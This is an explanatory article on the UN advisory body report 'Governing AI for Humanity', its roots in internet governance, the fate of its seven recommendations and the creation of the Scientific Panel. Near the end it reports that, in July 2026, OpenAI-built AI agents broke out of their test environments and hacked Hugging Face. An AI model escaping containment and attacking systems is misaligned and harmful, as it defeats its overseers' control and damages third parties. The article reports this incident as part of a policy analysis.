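# The UN advisory body report "Governing AI for Humanity", the bodies that followed it, and their roots in internet governance

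## From the internet governance summits to a UN advisory body on AI

*Governing AI for Humanity* is a report on international cooperation over artificial intelligence. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, wrote it and delivered it to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in September 2024 with seven recommendations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two of the institutions the group had asked for: a Scientific Panel, whose 40 members assess existing research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting. Both began work in 2026.

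Twenty years earlier, governments at the UN had a similar disagreement over who should run the internet. Their settlement created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions. The AI proposals grew partly out of that settlement and the attempts to improve on it.

### The dispute over who governs the internet

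The World Summit on the Information Society met twice, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The most contentious issue was control of the internet's names and addresses. The internet works only if everyone relies on the same master list of domains such as .com or .br. Since 1998, a Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), had coordinated that list under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. Many governments, including China's and Brazil's, objected that only the United States had this supervisory power. They wanted an intergovernmental arrangement, in which states would negotiate and decide. The United States and most of the companies and engineers who ran the networks wanted to keep the existing system.

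In Geneva, governments agreed to run the internet in a "multilateral, transparent and democratic" way and to give business and civil society a full part in it, wording that either camp could cite in its favour. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, later listed internet governance among the issues that the first phase could not resolve. Secretary-General Kofi Annan handed the problem to a Working Group on Internet Governance. As BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* recounts, the group's 2005 report and the drafting that followed kept the idea of an open forum separate from proposals for global oversight bodies. Governments could therefore accept the forum without conceding anything on oversight.

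The Pakistani ambassador Masood Khan led the talks that produced the final text, from 13 to 15 November 2005. According to ITU's record of the sessions, nine delegations and regional groups had submitted their own proposals for a single section.

The result was the Tunis Agenda for the Information Society. States wanting more control got a declaration that policy authority over internet-related public issues "is the sovereign right of States", and another that all governments should have an equal role. They also got a process called "enhanced cooperation", through which governments would carry out their international policy responsibilities on an equal footing but stay out of day-to-day technical operations. Defenders of the existing system got an acknowledgement that it had "worked effectively" with the private sector in the lead, and no new overseer for ICANN. Both sides agreed to the forum.

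Enhanced cooperation made little progress. In comments on a later UN report, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, wrote of fifteen years of failure to agree on what the phrase meant. The forum, which required far less of anyone, opened in Athens in 2006.

### What the IGF may and may not do

In paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" and gave it twelve tasks. "Stakeholders" here means the participants other than governments, namely companies, civil society, academics and the engineers who run technical systems. Most of the tasks involve discussion and making connections. Participants discuss public policy, including the contested issue of internet names and addresses, take up issues that no existing body covers, share good practice, and help developing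 countries take part. One task goes further by letting the forum identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations".

Under paragraph 77, the IGF has no oversight function, does not replace any existing institution and plays no part in running the internet. The process is "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding". Governments also wanted a lightweight, decentralised structure and a review within five years. The General Assembly renewed the mandate in 2010 and 2015 and made the forum permanent in 2025.

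BTW Media interprets these exclusions as part of the original design, meant to protect the remit of existing bodies and keep the forum open. This interpretation is persuasive, because a government has little reason to exclude its critics from a forum that cannot make decisions. But the lack of decision-making power also gives governments little reason to change course because of what they hear there, and the IGF has faced complaints of this sort for most of its existence.

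In practice the forum has a handful of working parts:

- Anyone may register for the annual meeting and speak in its sessions, whether minister or student.
- A Multistakeholder Advisory Group, whose members the Secretary-General appoints from governments, business, civil society and the technical community, shapes the programme, largely by choosing among session proposals from the public.
- A small secretariat at the UN's Geneva office prepares the meetings, assists the advisory group and coordinates the work that volunteers do between one annual meeting and the next, as Digital Watch's *IGF established* describes.
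- National and regional forums organise themselves along the same lines. The Tunis negotiators had encouraged multistakeholder processes at those levels too.
- For most of the IGF's history its money has come from voluntary contributions and not from the UN's regular budget.

No session ends in a negotiated text. The organisers publish proceedings and summaries, and states have nothing to sign.

### Four kinds of participation

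"Multistakeholder" describes any process in which these groups take part alongside governments. The term does not specify how much power they have, which varies widely among internet governance institutions.

Engineers make the decisions at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may join a working group and take part, mostly by email, as an individual rather than as a representative of an employer or a country. The groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. A chair declares consensus once the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some participants still disagree. Government officials have the same standing as anyone else. The standards are voluntary, and they succeed when companies build them into products.

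ICANN makes binding rules for domain names. Policies are developed by organised groups, including the companies that run and sell domain names, other businesses and non-commercial users, and then adopted by a board. They take effect through the contracts that domain name companies sign with ICANN rather than through a treaty. A committee of governments advises the board, which may reject the advice but must give reasons.

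The IGF is open discussion. Its doors are as wide as the IETF's, but there is no decision at the end.

Another arrangement is consultation before governments decide, as in the Tunis negotiation. Stakeholders made statements in nearly every session of Khan's subcommittee, and states then agreed the text among themselves. A company or campaign group with a good argument may change a draft, but it has no say over whether the draft passes. UN officials often call such processes multistakeholder too, so who may take part in a new body and who decides are separate questions.

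### The 2019 digital cooperation report

By the late 2010s the questions had spread from the internet to digital technology as a whole. In July 2018 Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with 20 members serving in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Panel submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. AI was one of many subjects in the report, and one of its recommendations was that life and death decisions should not be left to machines.

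On institutions they could not agree. According to APC, this is why the report held three models instead of one:

- "IGF Plus" would keep the forum and add what it lacked. One new unit would speed up cooperation between institutions on a given issue, another would draft policies and norms where it found gaps, and a help desk would assist governments that needed advice on digital policy.
- A "distributed co-governance architecture" would borrow from the way bodies such as the IETF and ICANN work. Loose networks of experts and interested groups would each design norms for one problem, and governments and companies could then adopt them.
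- A "digital commons architecture" took its cue from the way states handle shared domains such as space and the climate. Groups would work on separate tracks, each under a lead organisation, and meet yearly to take stock.

The Internet Governance Forum was the obvious place to discuss the first of these, IGF Plus. Its *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) opened a consultation on the model, and the forum scheduled a main session on it for its meeting that November. Meanwhile, UN officials asked member states and more than 300 organisations for their views on the whole report, and over 100 replied.

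### The 2020 Roadmap and the first proposal for an AI body

Guterres responded in the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which the United Nations (2020) issued on 29 May 2020 as document A/74/821. He saw momentum behind IGF Plus but left the choice of model open, and backed changes to the forum in the meantime. These included a high-level multistakeholder body to bring the forum's ideas to decision-making bodies, a narrower agenda, tracks for ministers and parliamentarians, and better fundraising.

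Guterres treated AI separately and described three shortcomings: developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. In paragraph 88, he announced a multistakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation to address these shortcomings.

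In the Roadmap, Guterres listed states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups as future members of the planned body. He also thought it could serve as a forum for exchanging best practice and views on AI standards, which would have made it somewhat like the IGF. The body that eventually met was made up of individuals rather than institutions, and it had a deadline for writing a report.

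The advisory body was formed more than three years after Guterres announced it in the Roadmap. The task fell to the office of the Envoy on Technology, a post he had also announced there. ITU describes that office as coordinating the plan.

The envoy who saw it through was Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat and former ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. He had earlier helped to run the 2018–2019 digital cooperation panel, which produced IGF Plus. The United Nations' appointment notice, *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill of India*, lists him as the panel's executive director and co-lead. It also credits him with helping to secure international recommendations on AI in autonomous weapons and a draft recommendation on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Gill headed the office behind the AI Advisory Body and appears on its list of members. The United Nations (2025)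 gives his later title as Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

### How the Advisory Body was put together

The UN called for candidates for the advisory body in August 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides from the UN AI Advisory Body's secretariat, gives a total of more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives a total of over 2,000 nominations. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries and convened them on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. They held their first meeting online the next day.

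Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, the Emirati AI minister Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for her criticism of AI training data.

The terms of reference, reprinted in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for 38 members and a "member Secretary". That seat presumably went to Gill, since his office supplied the secretariat. The Secretary-General chose the members from nominations by states and from a public call, seeking a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Every stakeholder group had a place on the executive committee. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers. The body was to avoid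 duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Its second report, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations for a new international agency.

Donors funded the work, as they do at the IGF. In a trust fund application, the UN's development programme (UNDP, 2023) invited donors to support the work "at a key juncture in multilateral governance of AI".

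The Advisory Body was less open than the IGF because people could not join it by registering. Its members were selected experts who could not make decisions for states. They and the people they consulted put forward options before governments decided.

### The interim report and its models

The first report appeared on 21 December 2023, "a mere two months" after the body was formed, as the law professor David Kaye wrote in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). The members endorsed it by what they called a majority consensus, which didn't require anyone to agree with every point.

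The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) sets out five guiding principles and seven functions that an institution, or a network of them, would need to perform, but it does not propose an institution. The functions range from regular scientific assessment of where AI is heading, perhaps every six months, at the soft end to emergency response and compliance with norms at the hard end. A table breaks them into fifteen smaller tasks with rough timetables. The members thought scientific assessment could be running within 6 to 12 months, and put enforcement and verification at 36 months.

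The members reviewed eleven existing organisations as possible models, including ICANN. They mentioned ICANN only once more, alongside the International Labour Organization (ILO), as an example of a body that has sought to "engage diverse stakeholders". They did not describe how ICANN makes policy or say which part of its design might suit AI, and they did not mention the IETF or the IGF. These omissions are a little surprising, because the fourth guiding principle is that governance should be "rooted in adaptive multistakeholder collaboration". When the members looked for ways to involve business and civil society, they turned to the ILO, where employers and unions sit alongside governments, and to the UN Global Compact, a scheme of voluntary corporate pledges.

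They developed other comparisons further, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for scientific assessment, the particle physics laboratory CERN for pooled research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency for reporting on safety. All three are organisations of states. The interim report likewise assigns primary responsibility to governments, along with international organisations and companies, while civil society and independent scientists would supply evidence and hold them to account.

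In comments on the interim report in spring 2024, US officials called any new UN panel, fund or mechanism premature and suggested that existing gatherings such as the IGF could host talks on making national AI rules compatible. They also criticized the analogy with climate change, arguing that the IPCC had succeeded because a good deal of evidence and agreement existed before it started, whereas AI researchers were still divided over what would count as evidence. This objection applies to a panel that must produce a single consensus view, but much less to one that reports where experts disagree.

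## What the 2024 report proposed, and what became of five of its recommendations

By the time the UN AI Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, governments, companies and international organisations had produced hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles for AI. The body found that most countries had no part in the main international efforts (a representation gap), that these efforts did not fit together (a coordination gap), and that commitments seldom led to action (an implementation gap).

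### Who takes part

As evidence for the first gap, the members checked which countries had endorsed each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none. Of the 54 African states, 48 had joined none, while every country in the UN's Western group had joined at least one.

The sample consisted of:

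- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and those of the G20, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

The choice of sample explains part of the result. The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, and no other country could have done so, because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement. The advisory body left out everything the UN had produced, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted one of those resolutions unanimously, so if agreeing to a resolution counts as taking part, including it would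 have left no country at zero. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives and gave countries no credit for membership of the European Union or the African Union alone. It conceded in a footnote that the seven initiatives "are not always directly comparable", since some come from standing organisations and others from one-off invitations.

The figure of 118 is therefore a poor measure of how many countries have a say on AI anywhere, but it does support the members' narrower point that interregional agreements outside the UN left out most of the developing world.

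"Governing AI for Humanity" also found poor coordination within the UN. It listed 27 existing instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding but written for other purposes, such as civil aviation or children's rights. Another 29 documents dealt with AI directly, none of them binding. UN agencies also tended to work with one kind of ministry each (UNESCO with education and culture, ITU with telecommunications), so no agency covered AI as a whole. The implementation gap was partly a lack of money and skills in poorer countries and partly a lack of any follow-up on promises by governments and companies.

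### Seven recommendations

| | Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific panel | Yearly reports on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks |
| 2 | Policy dialogue | Twice-yearly talks among governments and stakeholders |
| 3 | Standards exchange | A register of technical standards and a place to debate them |
| 4 | Capacity development network | Linked centres sharing trainers, computing power and data |
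| 5 | Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries without them |
| 6 | Data framework | Shared principles and model contracts for AI training data |
| 7 | AI office | A small UN staff to support the rest |

The members meant these proposals to work as one system. The panel's yearly survey of risks would help set the agenda for the dialogue, and its review of the science would inform the standards. The standards would guide the training at the capacity centres. The fund would send money through those centres, and both the fund and the centres would support shared stores of data. One office would serve nearly all of the system, which the members expected to cost less than giving each part its own staff. The drawback is that losing one part weakens the parts that depend on it. Without the fund, for example, the capacity network has only the resources its own centres can bring.

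The panel and the dialogue went through the General Assembly together, while the other five recommendations took separate routes.

### The standards exchange

The number of AI standards from the main international bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 in June 2024. Those bodies are ITU, IEEE (an engineers' association), and ISO and IEC (which set standards across most industries). They had no agreed definitions for basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

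The Advisory Body proposed a clearing house that would keep a register of definitions and standards, look for gaps, and hold debates about the standards and how standards bodies make them. It did not want the UN to write more standards. Standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would take part. The standards bodies could begin with a summit and repeat it every year.

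ITU, ISO and IEC acted quickly on this recommendation. They held their first AI standards summit in India in October 2024 and proposed a searchable database there, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) records that they launched it on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870, some still in draft. ITU names the Internet Engineering Task Force among the contributors, so internet engineers have a place in the UN's AI arrangements, though only as contributors to this database.

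According to ITU, the database links to pages where a reader can download a standard or find out how to buy it, but does not contain the standards themselves. ITU also planned a committee to oversee the database, with members drawn from the contributing standards bodies. This is a narrower group than the Advisory Body had in mind, and its members are unlikely to be the toughest critics of how standards bodies work.

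The summits offer more room for debate. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that more than 300 people from 65 countries attended the second, in Seoul in December 2025. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), ISO, IEC and ITU promised in a joint statement there to take more account of the social side of AI and to study how standards and human rights affect each other. The register and the summits now exist, but a list of standards does not resolve the complaint that prompted the proposal, that standards leave the meaning of "fairness" unsettled.

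### The capacity network

The Advisory Body used a ranking of supercomputers as a rough guide to how unevenly the world's computing power is spread. None of the top 100 was in a developing country, and only one of the top 300 was in Africa.

The report proposed a network of centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. They would provide trainers, computing time and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems. They would also teach public officials how to govern AI, run fellowships, and offer environments for testing systems before use. Because expensive computers often stand idle, centres could share them by the hour. The members called this a "distributed-CERN" because the computers would stay where they were instead of being gathered in one laboratory.

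Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea at the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), and UN officials invited other governments to nominate centres. The network formally began in Geneva on 5 July 2026. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, joined as the first German member after the German foreign ministry nominated it (HIIG, 2026). Most of the other members are universities, research centres and civil society organisations, from more than 20 countries. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that China has also nominated a centre.

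So far the network has members and a purpose, but at the launch HIIG described it as in an "early, constitutive phase", with its structures and rules still to be worked out. HIIG did not say how much computing power anyone had offered. In November 2026 participants at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, were still proposing that governments, businesses and philanthropies together create shared regional pools of the chips that run AI systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools would give every country a basic level of computing power. The Advisory Body had asked for much the same thing two years earlier.

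### The global fund

The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide". The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into AI in 2023. Part of this would be computing time, training, models or data that companies gave away or sold below market price. An independent board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies.

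The members thought a "relatively modest" fund could pay for enough shared computing capacity to train small and medium-sized models, for example to teach farmers in their own language. It could also pay for good datasets in fields where nobody stands to profit from making them. The members did not promise poor countries the most advanced computers, which even rich countries struggled to get.

The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals, was a discouraging precedent for the AI fund. It raised $57.7 million in 2023 from about 16 donors. Companies had given it $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023. Even the low estimate for the AI fund was six times the SDG fund's yearly income, and that estimate relied heavily on money from the private sector.

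Governments did not create the fund in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy they adopted days after the report came out. They instead asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the fund proposal into account (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). His reply, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers by what they can already do with AI. Those in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and connections, few usable datasets and hardly any trained staff. Private investors will mostly stay away because the likely returns are too low for the risk. For these countries, Guterres suggested a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and paid for from taxes, philanthropy or aid. Countries in the top tier build their own large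 models and may need no basic support. The tiers make a reasonable case for grants to countries that private investors avoid, but those grants would still need a donor.

Guterres went further in New Delhi in February 2026, when he called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion. He described this as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, UN News (2026) reported. He gave no period for the sum, so it cannot be compared directly with the Advisory Body's yearly estimate. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, but no launch or pledges appear to have followed by late November. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the fundraising will probably fall to his successor.

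Cost explains much of the difference in outcomes. The fund needs new money every year, whereas the database lists documents that standards bodies were already producing, and governments could join the network by nominating an existing institution.

### The data framework and the AI office

The sixth recommendation concerned the data that developers use to train AI. The Advisory Body described the market for this data as something of a "wild west", in which some companies took whatever they could and hid it inside their systems, while others bought exclusive access. Large parts of the world barely appeared in the data. About half of the leading health datasets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

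The members proposed starting with common definitions and principles, then adding practical agreements one at a time. These could include model contracts, which parties in different countries can adopt instead of negotiating from scratch, and data trusts. In a data trust, people or organisations set the terms on which trustees control access to their data, and keep their legal rights over it. A hospital group might allow researchers to train a diagnostic model on its records but forbid any other use. None of this had to be binding law, and it would create no new rights over data. The members suggested that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) begin the process, because it already writes model laws for electronic commerce.

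In the Global Digital Compact, governments instead started by asking another UN body, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, to set up a working group on data governance and report to the General Assembly. The group covers data governance in general, as it bears on development. Its discussions may produce principles that apply to AI training data, but it has not been told to draft the contracts and trusts that the Advisory Body wanted.

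The AI office came closer to the original plan. The Advisory Body asked for a small unit in the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General, borrow staff from other agencies and act as the "glue" between the new bodies. The unit's first-year targets included a working design for the global fund and money for the first projects within six months. The UN instead turned the technology envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at the start of 2025, still under Amandeep Singh Gill. AI is only part of the office's work, but it does several of the jobs the Advisory Body listed. It led the work on the 2025 financing proposals, and it supported the event where Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the capacity network, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*.

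### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The members decided against recommending the international agency that their terms of reference had allowed for. They wrote that nobody in their consultations had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. There was also a legal obstacle, because an agency can only enforce obligations that states have accepted, and no treaty set any out. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

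They left the door open by naming developments that could justify a change of course:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said no system showed in 2024.

An agency might then set safety standards, watch for systems that threatened international peace, investigate accidents, check that states kept their commitments and coordinate emergency responses.

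The members recognized that AI moves fast enough that a response which waits for a clear threat "will come too late", yet they proposed to wait. As a compromise, they wanted the scientific panel to commission research on the thresholds and governments to use the policy dialogue to share information about serious incidents. This would give some warning, but a treaty and an inspectorate would still take years to build afterwards.

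### The institutions it learned from

In a box on past institutions, the members drew four lessons for AI. The first was that governments need a shared understanding of the science before they can agree on policy, as the climate panel (IPCC) had shown.

"Governing AI for Humanity" cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, as models for standards. Government and industry experts write ICAO's safety rules, and states can restrict market access for those who fail to comply. FATF has no treaty. Its members review one another, and a bad review damages a country's reputation.

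The Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) served as examples of coordinated monitoring. The IAEA and CERN were also examples under the last heading, for giving countries access to a technology and its benefits. The IAEA helps states with peaceful nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. The members doubted that this bargain would work for AI, because AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, may be cheap to build and easy to hide.

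ICANN, the IETF and the IGF are not among the models. Their absence is most noticeable in the lesson on standards, which the members introduced by praising multistakeholder collaboration. The IETF has set standards that way for decades, but it cannot punish anyone who ignores them, whereas ignoring ICAO or FATF standards can have serious consequences. That may be why the members left it out, although they did not say so. The IGF appears elsewhere in the report as one of several existing meetings where people could discuss AI policy.

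The report's only comparison with the internet's design is in paragraph 156, on the global fund. The members likened their hopes for AI to the internet's "original vision" of a "distributed but connected infrastructure", with models, data and computers that work together across many owners. They added that this would not happen by itself and would need money. The comparison covers only how the technology fits together and does not address who should make the rules, which had been the dispute in Tunis.

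### Too weak or too ambitious

Objections to the Advisory Body's approach have come from opposite sides. When it consulted on its interim report, some international and civil society organisations asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate. The Advisory Body replied with the same argument it made about the agency, that enforcement has to wait for a treaty. That is legally correct, but it leaves companies and governments free to ignore all seven recommendations.

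The US government worries about the reverse. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told governments not to let their talks on AI "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Advisory Body had tried to prevent this fear two years earlier by writing that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable", but this evidently did not reassure the US government.

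This was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control. In July 2026, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators could trace the agents to OpenAI, so the case does not meet the threshold on untraceable systems. But the first threshold requires only the prospect of systems that people cannot contain, and the escape makes it hard to argue that this prospect is remote.

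In September Guterres said that isolated voluntary pauses in AI development, which nobody could verify, would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In Bridgetown on 23 November he urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. He did not explicitly call for an agency, but credible oversight would need some of the monitoring and verification powers that the Advisory Body had chosen not to recommend in 2024.

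## The 2025 resolution and the Scientific Panel

In the Global Digital Compact of 22 September 2024, UN member states promised to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The 2024 report had come out three days earlier.

The commitment to create the Panel is better credited to the Advisory Body's interim report than to its final report. The interim report had put regular scientific assessment on the agenda nine months before the final report, which came out only three days before 193 governments adopted the agreement containing the commitment. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington therefore gives the final report too much credit when she calls the Panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The final report could still influence the details, however, because states had left those to later talks.

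### The drafts of 2025

Those talks began in New York in January 2025, with Spain and Costa Rica as co-facilitators. They ended in the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers both bodies. The table compares the resolution's rules for the Panel with those in the General Assembly's second, third and fourth revisions of the draft.

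| | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | No explicit limit | Outside the resolution | Outside all activities of both bodies | As in revision 4 |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Cap on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
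| Nominations by states | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| UN employees | No rule | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |

Diplomats had settled on 40 members and three-year terms by revision 2, but they had not yet explicitly excluded military AI. That draft used the words "non-military domain" only in describing the Compact, so the Panel might have argued that it could study military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates the first explicit limit to 24 June 2025. In revision 4, diplomats extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The Panel therefore cannot even summarise published research on autonomous weapons.

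Nominees and serving members now have to disclose their conflicts of interest. But diplomats dropped the phrase "actual, potential and perceived", which leaves people more room to decide what counts as a conflict of their own. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union welcomed the consensus. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said nobody should mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities. At the same meeting, the United States called for a recorded vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it, but it did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution.

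The resolution provided no new UN money, so Guterres had to staff both bodies from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in its eighty-second session. That session starts in September 2027, before the first Panel members' terms end in February 2029.

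### The panel proposed and the panel created

The Panel is almost the same size as the Advisory Body, but its members serve for three years instead of one, and Guterres cannot choose them alone. He issues a public call with published criteria, then recommends 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

The Advisory Body had wanted annual, quarterly and ad hoc reports. States asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs whenever the Panel thinks them necessary. The briefs can replace the ad hoc reports, but states provided no substitute for the quarterly ones. They also confined the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". On a plain reading, the Panel therefore cannot commission new research on thresholds for an AI agency, which the Advisory Body had wanted it to do.

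### How governments influence the Panel and the IPCC

The Advisory Body and its American critics had both judged the idea of a scientific panel by comparing it with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives the closest account of how the two panels differ. Tony Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote it after representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

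At the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Governments go through the summary line by line. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

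Governments vote on the Scientific Panel's members but have no formal control over what the members then write. The co-chairs hear states' views in the Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, but no state has to approve the report. The Panel can therefore work much faster than the IPCC, whose climate summaries governments approve line by line. However, governments can disown the Panel's findings more easily because they have not accepted them, as they do when they approve an IPCC summary.

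States could have chosen something in between. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), published at Oxford during the negotiations, proposed that experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council could review it and add comments. The proposal was meant to balance "scientific independence with political legitimacy", and Oweke's main concern is that the Panel may fail to do this.

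According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree, so they passed a vague resolution with no rules of procedure and no process for writing them. The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs were left to write the rules, although most of the members had little experience of how the UN works. Oweke argues that governments will trust the Panel only if it is open about how it makes decisions, and that scientists will trust it only if it has strict methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts.

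One reply, which Oweke partly concedes, is that the lack of rules leaves the members free to design methods for a field that moves much faster than climate science. A plenary of 193 states might still be arguing over the rules. But people will trust the members with this freedom only if they publish what they decide. Their first report gives the number of meetings but, as Tucker and colleagues complain, does not explain how the members settle disagreements.

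According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a working group of all the UN agencies with an interest in AI. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU, UNESCO and other agencies. As a safeguard, those who help with editing and drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

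### The vote on the members

Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

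The vote took place only because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US delegate calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the Panel, which cannot regulate anything and is not even allowed to prescribe policy. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later regulation, since shared evidence makes it easier for other governments to ask for shared rules.

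Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. Paraguay and Tunisia gave no reason in the UN's account of the meeting. Among those in favour, China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

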